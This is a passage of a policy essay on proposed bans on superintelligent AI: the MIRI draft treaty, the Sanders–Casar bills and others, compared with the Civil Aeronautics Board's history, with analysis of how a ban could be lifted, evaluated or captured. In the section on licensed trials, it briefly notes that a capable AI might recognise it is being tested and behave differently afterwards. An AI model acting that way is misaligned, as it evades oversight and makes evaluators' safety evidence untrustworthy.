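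The MIRI draft defines ASI as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so member states would also give up work that moves materially towards it. The draft reverses the burden of proof by treating anyone who breaks its limits on AI development without permission as trying to build ASI.

The main limit applies to training, the process in which a computer adjusts a model until it performs well. The proposal would prohibit training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could still use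 existing models.

To enforce the limit, governments would track down AI chips and move any group equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, because these can make up for having fewer chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, and the two leading governments would place auditors inside some organisations.

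The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions. The draft also lets any member state act alone against anyone building ASI, even in a country that has not joined. That state may use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

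The treaty has no expiry date. All members would meet every three years to review how it was working. They could recommend changes, but only the Council could adopt them. The explanation of the treaty lists conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions. One is a research field with "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also lists an established consensus that the methods would work on ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

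The treaty's articles on revision and duration contain none of these tests. The two governments could agree to lift the ban for commercial reasons before any of the research problems were solved, and either one could keep the ban in place after researchers had met all the conditions.

A member could also leave with twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording taken from arms treaties. It would first have to disable or hand over its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, and it would still face attack if it then tried to build ASI. Scher and colleagues found no precedent for exit terms this strict, and they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The terms would probably restrain a small country better than either of the two powers that run the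 Council, because a superpower that left to build ASI would have a strong reason to keep its chips.

### The bills in Congress

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds people across most domains. The summary's definition covers much more, since a system can match people at many tasks without exceeding them at most. Whoever interpreted the definition would decide how much AI the ban covered.

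Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently. The summary gives no condition for lifting the ban, so Congress would have to repeal it. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

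The department would therefore end the pause by writing rules, without having to show that advanced AI had become safe. If it were slow or short of staff, the pause would continue. But a president who wanted the pause over could appoint a secretary who wrote weak rules quickly. The bill would create a board of experts to advise the department, but the sponsors don't describe the board as having any power to stop such a secretary. The Civil Aeronautics Board's members had fixed terms and came from both parties, whereas a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will.

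Sanders presents the bill partly as a response to promises that, in his view, AI companies broke. According to a release from his office, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their systems outran their safeguards. Each company would have judged for itself whether that had happened. The bill would give the decision to a public body, but it has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

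In March, Sanders had introduced a different kind of suspension, which would halt construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). To meet this condition, Congress would have to require federal safety reviews, give local communities a say in approving data centres, and protect workers and the environment, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Congress would decide when to pass these laws and whether they met the condition.

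### Conditions with nobody to judge them

The best-known condition for lifting a ban comes from an October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in" (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as a call to delay superintelligence rather than give it up for good.

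The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists agreed. They do not agree yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But the survey does not show how far that share of respondents would have to fall to count as a consensus, so a government eager to build superintelligence could declare one when the share reached 10 per cent, while a cautious government could still deny it at 2 per cent.

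Public support is easier to measure, though it can change quickly. Mowshowitz reports that in the institute's own polling, 64 per cent agreed with the statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The institute is a campaign group with an interest in the result, but the gap is wide.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with national laws and new institutions that should, "with correct execution", prevent anyone from building ASI for twenty years. International institutions would then keep the restrictions from collapsing under rivalry between states, while scientists learned how to build powerful AI that people could control. Twenty years is an estimate of how long the measures would hold, and the plan's announcement sets no date for ending them. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's director,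 Andrea Miotti (2026), argued that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* describes a 2024 proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would make exceptions for particular models and leave the general rule in place. A company could build a more general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below a set level, such as 0.002 per cent a year, or one chance in 50,000. The proposal describes this as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Like an airline applying to the Board for a certificate, the company would have to prove its case. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for losing control of an AI, so a numerical limit would be less objective than it looks beside the Board's test of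 "public convenience and necessity".

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Who may lift it, and on what evidence | Expiry, review or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Developing ASI, large training runs and some research | US–China council, technical body, member states | The council by consensus; evidence suggested but not binding | No expiry; review every three years; withdrawal with 12 months' notice |
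| Sanders and Casar's ban | Developing or deploying ASI | New US department | Congress, by repeal; no test given | Permanent |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development | New US department | The department, once its rules and reviews exist | No date |
| Data centre bill | Building or upgrading large AI data centres | Energy and Commerce departments | Congress, by passing the required laws | No date |
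| Future of Life Institute's statement | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | Nobody named; scientific consensus and public support | No date |
| *A Narrow Path* | Developing ASI | National, then international institutions | No rule in the announcement | Intended to hold for 20 years |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | General AI above a set risk level | A regulator, drawing on public AI safety institutes | The regulator, model by model, on a risk estimate | None given |

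### When the members cannot agree

A ban can expire unless its members renew it, or continue until they agree to lift it. The choice matters only when the members disagree, because then the first kind of ban ends and the second continues.

Suppose that ten years into a ban, the United States and China each have a 70 per cent chance of wanting to keep it, independently of each other. If renewing the ban requires both votes, it survives with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If lifting it requires both votes, the probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 per cent. Adding a third country with the same 70 per cent chance changes the figures to 34 and 97 per cent. Scher and colleagues would allow their council to grow, and each new member with a veto would make the ban harder to lift. In practice, governments would respond to the same evidence and to each other, which would narrow the gap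 between the two rules, but the gap would close only if they always agreed.

A right to leave has the opposite effect. If either government could leave without penalty, and the other then saw no point in continuing alone, the lasting ban would survive only if both wanted it, and the figure would fall back to 49 per cent. The draft therefore depends on its harsh exit terms, and the possibility that a superpower might not obey them is a serious weakness.

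Some industry leaders would probably stop supporting a slowdown once a rival broke it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too. Both remarks appear in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

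A lasting ban can also weaken while its text stays the same. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen to about a third each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 81 times as many at the start. The treaty's limits on research are meant to slow this trend, though Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue. The director-general could tighten the training limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A divided council would therefore keep the ban but lose the ability to tighten it. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, warns that within a few years building superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody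 could monitor it.

In the United States, a law with no end date stays in force until both chambers and the President agree to repeal it, or until two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would have that protection. With a sunset clause like the one in the 1978 airline law, either chamber could end the ban by doing nothing. The proposed halt on data centres would also stay by default, since ending it would take several new laws.

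The written duration of older treaties has been a poor guide to how long they lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide after twenty-five years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

### Three views on how long a ban should last

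The most prominent opponents of a ban object to slowing down at all. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. MIRI wants a long halt, but its draft agreement raises the narrower concern that a restriction would outlive its purpose. The draft acknowledges that the agreement contains "elements that could be misused for authoritarian abuse", including the tracking of researchers. It also says that "overzealous actors could, if left unchecked, impose misguided restrictions" on the public for little benefit.

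Their main answer is that a race would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. That is a reason to prefer a ban, but it does not explain how governments would be made to stop tracking researchers once the danger had passed. Some supporters of a ban also want superintelligence eventually, and a permanent ban would prevent its benefits as well as its risks. One person who signed the 2025 statement explained in *The Perpetual Technological Cage* that without a global consensus "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't".

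Scher and colleagues worry more about lifting a ban too soon. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but "also might not be enough". In a talk published as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI speaker called plans that would leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems "pretty dangerous". In the press release for his bill, Sanders compared AI development to a race towards a cliff and said that the driver should "hit the brakes" and not merely slow down.

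The authors add that governments can prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem turns out to be easier than expected. This is their best argument for having no end date, because people could recover from a ban that lasted too long but perhaps not from an uncontrolled superintelligence. The argument is weaker under their own voting rule, which would let one government stop the others from shortening the halt.

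Those who favour a time limit have been less exact. The 2023 open letter signed by Elon Musk and more than a thousand others asked AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", which sets a minimum length but no end date. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes Thomas Larsen's proposal that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown so that superintelligence arrives over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Companies would keep building more capable systems during that time, so the proposal would slow development rather than ban it.

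None of these advocates has asked for a ban that would end on a fixed date unless governments renewed it. An end date would force governments to look at the evidence again and make the ban's supporters argue for keeping it. But every company and government would also know when the race could restart. They could spend the last years of the ban recruiting researchers and planning data centres, and some would be tempted to start early.

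## Whether an AI-ban body could dismantle its own mandate

A ban with no end date lasts until somebody decides that it is no longer needed. At the Board, the officials who ran the controls eventually decided this themselves. An AI-ban body is any agency that enforces a prohibition like those now proposed. None exists, so we can only infer from the Board and a few other agencies whether one would do the same.

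### The Board in arguments about AI

Opponents of technology regulation cited the Board years before anyone drafted an AI ban. Technology Liberation Front's *Remembering What Regulatory Capture Looked Like* (2011) used it as a case study of capture, drawing on Thomas McCraw's history *Prophets of Regulation*. In 2019 a speaker at the FTC compared proposed rules for large digital platforms with the Board's and the ICC's controls on transport, and called them "old solutions to old complaints".

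John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, extends the argument about airlines to AI. In an essay quoted in Sooran's *Cochrane's Law*, he writes that removing government controls on telephones, airlines, broadcasting and trucks did not cause the predicted harm to consumers and safety, and that the controls really had damaged innovation and competition. He thinks big technology companies are already using fears about AI safety to hold back open-source projects and start-ups. He would regulate AI only after experience had shown what harm it does. In his conclusion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he trusts competition and existing institutions to remedy problems "as they occur".

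The Board's history supports part of this, since its rules did protect established airlines. But Congress removed the controls on fares and routes and kept the safety rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration still decides which aircraft may carry passengers. An AI ban is more like a safety rule than a fare control. Its supporters doubt that anyone would get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence, while Cochrane's approach assumes that people would survive their mistakes and learn from them.

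In *Disbanding the FCC*, Mark Jamison puts Kahn first in a list of deregulatory heroes and thinks President Trump is earning a place on it by removing barriers to AI. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, takes his main lesson from the FCC, whose rules he says locked entrepreneurs in an "innovation cage". He argues that computer companies flourished because they were "born free", with no regulator of their own. If he is right, not banning AI at all would be the surest way to avoid an obsolete ban.

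Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, draws the opposite lesson from the Board. In Senate testimony, Sitaraman (2025) recalled Congress's fear in 1938 that, without controls, airlines would fail or merge until few were left. In the LPE Project interview *Why Flying Is Miserable and Why It Doesn’t Have to Be*, he defended the limits on entry, saying that without them a newcomer could have served only the most profitable places and taken business from airlines that charged the same prices everywhere.

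Sitaraman wants tighter rules for both airlines and AI, according to PBS's *Author Offers Solutions for Airline and AI Regulation* (2024). Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) warn that regulators who wait until they understand a technology may find that its industry has become powerful enough to delay, weaken or block their rules. Their proposed rules would limit the market power of AI and cloud companies, for example by separating the two businesses, but would not stop anyone from developing AI. California's cheap fares count against Sitaraman's view of the Board, but the warning about waiting does not depend on that view.

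Other writers look to aviation more broadly. In *How to Regulate AI?*, Mukunda (2025) proposes airlines as a model. He begins with warnings that AI might help someone design a biological weapon, so he seems to have aviation's safety rules in mind. Susan Dudley, who interviewed Kahn, compared AI with commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet in an essay summarised in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Lessons from the Past for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

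Most of these writers are arguing about whether to impose controls, but one online reply to Cochrane bears more directly on how a ban would end. In *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, the commenter agrees that governments would regulate AI badly and so favours an international pause, which needs less technical competence from officials. This is a good argument about starting a ban, but to end one, officials would have to judge whether a new kind of AI was safe, which requires the competence the commenter thinks governments lack.

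The table lists what helped to end the Board's controls and the nearest counterpart under an AI ban. The right-hand column is inference.

| Condition | The Board | An AI-ban body |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison outside the controls | Intrastate airlines in California and Texas | Countries outside the ban, permitted systems, licensed trials |
| Cheap experiments | Discount fares, which the Board could suspend | Trials in which one failure might be permanent |
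| The regulated firms | Mostly wanted to keep the controls | Mostly want to escape them, with exceptions |
| Leaders | Presidents chose people open to reform | Governments would probably choose believers in the ban at first |
| Legislators | Cannon stopped defending the old system | Congress or, under a treaty, two rival governments |

### What could play California's part

Airline reformers could point to two fares for the same flight. The intrastate airlines had provided a smaller experiment before the 1978 Act, which Stout told a House committee was the closest thing economics has to a controlled experiment in the airline industry. A successful AI ban would allow no such comparison. If nobody built superintelligence and no catastrophe followed, supporters would say the ban had worked, while critics would say there had never been any danger.

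Countries outside the ban would be the closest equivalent to the intrastate airlines, because they could build AI that members could not. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is designed to stop them, so officials could make the comparison only if the ban had failed. A country that built superintelligence in secret would publish little about it, and if it lost control, the evidence would come too late to use. Countries with slightly looser limits would provide more useful evidence. If one allowed training runs ten times larger than its neighbours did, officials could compare the benefits and accidents, though only for systems much less capable than those they feared.

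Systems the ban permitted, such as AI for designing drugs, would show how much people could gain without superintelligence. They would show much less about its danger, because the fear is about systems that can do almost anything. Economists had similar trouble with lightly traveled air routes, but they could at least study the busy ones directly. Good narrow systems would also weaken the case for lifting the ban, because superintelligence would have less to add.

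A body could also license trials, as drug regulators already do and much as Robson proposed to open a few routes in 1975. According to the AI Now Institute, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has power over drug companies because it controls their entry to the market, and the equivalent checkpoints for AI are haphazard. A ban that controlled the supply of chips would create a checkpoint. But a trial of superintelligence might endanger everybody, not only the participants, as in a drug trial. A capable system might also recognise that it was on trial and behave differently afterwards.

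Independent evaluators could check claims about AI, much as GAO checked Keeler's airline figures by repeating his work with different assumptions. METR, a nonprofit that measures which tasks AI models can complete, and the UK's AI Security Institute already test companies' models. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability more easily than it can prove that none exists, and under a ban the evaluators would have no forbidden models to examine. They could still predict how each new permitted model would behave and then test those predictions. Over time, the results could show whether anyone understood these systems well enough to be trusted with larger ones.

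### How much evidence would be enough

Suppose lifting a ban would bring a gain B if things went well and a loss L if people lost control of the new AI, and let p be the chance of losing control. Lifting the ban is better on average than keeping it when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, so p must be below B/(B + L). When L is far larger than B, this limit is almost exactly B/L. If the loss were 10,000 times the gain, the body should lift the ban only if the chance of losing control were below about 1 in 10,000.

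Trials could in principle show this. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row, which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 trials. A regulator who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial failed, the regulator would need about 47,000 in total.

| Size of the loss compared with the gain | Lift if the chance of failure is below | Trials needed with no failure |
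|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 100 times | about 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 10,000 times | about 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 million times | about 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

The Board was near the top of this table. If it let the wrong airline onto a route, the airline could withdraw, though some shareholders would lose money and some passengers would have to change their plans. Its members did not need to be nearly certain before they approved a discount fare.

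Nobody knows where an AI ban belongs in the table. The ratio of 10,000 is only an illustration. Cochrane would presumably choose a much lower one, while someone who counts human extinction as the loss of every future generation would choose a higher one. B is also smaller than it first appears, because if the alternative to lifting the ban today is lifting it next year with better evidence, the gain is only the value of one year's head start.

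The trials would also provide weaker evidence than the arithmetic implies. If every trial carried the full danger, a system right at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe during the 30,000 trials. Officials would therefore have to run trials in which a failure did little damage, perhaps by isolating the system from the internet, and would learn less about how it behaved with real power. All 30,000 runs of one model would also share any hidden flaw it had, so they would provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent tests.

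The test would also reject many systems that were safe enough. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted level, would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. A body could require only about 10,000 trials without a failure if it began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and then judged by its average estimate after the trials. But the result would depend heavily on the starting assumption, and each side would argue for its own.

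Engineers certify an airliner by testing its parts until they break, learning why, and using that understanding to predict how the whole aircraft will behave, rather than by flying it 30,000 times to see whether it crashes. An AI-ban body would probably need evidence of this kind, since trials alone could hardly meet the standard. Such evidence would be more like Keeler's calculation of what an efficient airline ought to charge than like a simple comparison of two fares, and a senator or a voter would find it harder to check.

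The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) uses similar reasoning against early regulation. It recommends applying existing laws to AI while evidence accumulates, because waiting keeps options open and new mandates might do irreversible harm. Supporters of a ban also want to keep their options open, but they think building superintelligence is the irreversible step. The airline reformers never faced this dispute, because a later Congress could largely repair any harm from regulating or deregulating airlines.

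### Who would press for the ban to end

The Board's controls cost each passenger a little and protected the airlines, most of which wanted to keep them. An AI ban would cost each developer a great deal, giving the regulated firms the strongest reason to campaign against it. Stigler's theory would then predict early pressure to lift the ban from companies with billions at stake, while the people exposed to the danger would each have little reason to organise. The airline reformers had to overcome industry opposition to deregulation, whereas a body that wanted to keep a necessary ban would have to resist industry pressure to lift it.

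Not every company would want the ban lifted. Under a limit on training, firms that already had the best models could keep selling them without facing better ones, much as the trunk carriers relied on routes they had held since the 1930s. Smaller rivals would be in Southwest's position, unable to compete using the models they were capable of building. Companies have asked for regulation before. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* reports that Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" that technology firms were asking Congress for it. R Street opposes an AI licensing agency, so it had reason to stress how unusual this was.

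The public could support either keeping or ending an AI ban. Reason Foundation's *U.S. air travelers would benefit from more airline deregulation, not re-regulation* lists the American Conservative Union, the American Association of Retired Persons and Sears Roebuck alongside Ralph Nader among the supporters of airline reform. Patients waiting for new drugs and scientists short of computing power might form a similar coalition against an AI ban. The airline coalition had little industry money, but this one would have funding from AI developers, so it could succeed on weaker evidence.

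In 2026 some people inside the AI companies called for slower development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between governments. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

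Coxon's resignation is better evidence of conviction than the executives' statements, because it cost him money. Amodei was asking for a slower pace, which falls well short of a ban and, if it bound everyone, would protect a leading company from being overtaken. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Some leading firms would probably accept a ban for as long as it also held back their rivals.

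### Who would run the body

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the president would nominate the new department's secretary and the Senate would vote on the nomination. The draft treaty's director-general would work under the US–China council.

The first people appointed to run the body would probably have to believe in the ban, even if no rule said so. A government that had just outlawed superintelligence would be unlikely to choose someone who thought the danger was imaginary, and the experts most willing to take the job would be the most worried ones. Such people can change their minds, as Kahn did about airline competition, but Kahn had doubts on both sides when he joined the CAB. Later, a president who disliked the ban could require appointees to oppose it. Neither kind of appointee would be like Robson, who had no fixed view when he started.

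The staff would also have different experiences. J. Michael Roach had lost faith in the Board while writing up its decisions. Inspectors who tracked chips would learn whether companies were obeying the limits, but little about whether the limits were necessary. They might also notice that better training methods had made the limits less effective. Stout reports that Breyer regarded airline regulation as the clearest case of "mismatch", in which a government applies a tool to a problem the tool was not designed to solve. Pulsifer's group had reached a similar conclusion, but staff who saw an AI limit failing would be more likely to ask for a stricter one.

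Close contact with the industry could make the body's officials more willing to loosen the ban. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which applies Stigler's theory of regulatory capture to AI policy, notes that capture can happen without corruption, through gaps in expertise and officials who move between government and industry. An AI-ban body would need people who understood the most advanced systems. Many would have worked for the companies it restricted, and could double their pay by going back.

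Whatever officials believed, they would have reason to fear lifting the ban too early more than keeping it too long. If they lifted it and disaster followed, everybody would know who had lifted it. If they kept it for ten years too long, people would miss out on medicines and discoveries without knowing it. Kahn faced much less of this pressure. When an airline failed after 1978, its shareholders and workers suffered, but other airlines took over many of its routes and no chairman had to answer for a catastrophe.

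### Reform, deadlock or early collapse

Optimists can point out that scholars, including Levine, predicted the Board's future badly. An AI-ban body could also reform in stages, as the Board did, by raising its training limits a little at a time and watching what happened.

Biotechnology offers a closer precedent than airlines. In 1974 scientists called for a pause on some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines that forbade the experiments it considered most dangerous. It began to relax them in 1978, as laboratories gained experience without the harm people had feared. So officials can loosen their own precautions. However, they had many small experiments to learn from, and most accidents would have been limited to a single laboratory.

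Pessimists can point to Cochrane's examples of fear persisting despite the evidence, though he chose them to make a point. He says Europe has essentially banned genetically modified foods without scientific evidence of harm, and that regulators stifled nuclear power in the 1970s over small exposures to radiation. His stem cell example fits less well. He says the Bush administration banned research on new embryonic stem cell lines in 2001, but it only withheld federal funding, and President Obama reversed the policy in 2009. Even so, an AI ban would be harder to end than any of these restrictions if two rival governments each held a veto and neither could point to a country where superintelligence had turned out well.

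A third possibility is that a ban would collapse before the danger had passed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. According to the article, companies and governments already use this claim to justify dismantling rules. It argues that deregulation on these grounds fails even as a national security policy. The claim would be more tempting under a ban, because governments would suspect each other of cheating.

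The Board's history makes early collapse easier to imagine. Robson and Kahn greatly loosened the controls before Congress acted, using discretion that Timm had used to tighten them. A secretary who wanted to please the AI companies could use similar discretion to approve almost anything near the limit. The industry would not need to repeal the ban if it could choose who interpreted it. Reformers who admire the Board's flexibility would have to accept that an AI-ban body would still have that flexibility if the industry captured it.

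Early collapse seems the most likely outcome for a purely national ban, since one election could replace the person in charge. A treaty body with two vetoes seems more likely to be unable to change its ban until one of the great powers withdrew. Evidence-based reform looks least likely under either design, mainly because researchers have no agreed way to show that superintelligence would be safe. If they found one, this ranking would be much less certain.

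Some of the evidence that could disprove this conclusion would appear before a ban was due to end. At a confirmation hearing, senators could ask the nominee what result would persuade them to lift the ban. It would be a good sign if the nominee named one and their successors kept to it. If the nominee had to promise never to lift the ban, or to lift it quickly, that would suggest that evidence would not affect the decision. The first loosening of a limit would be more informative. If it followed several years in which evaluators had correctly predicted how new models behaved, the body would be acting roughly as the Board did after the first discount fares. If it came weeks after a rival country announced a more powerful system, or after the head of the body was replaced, with no new safety result in between, it would be more accurate to say the ban was collapsing early.
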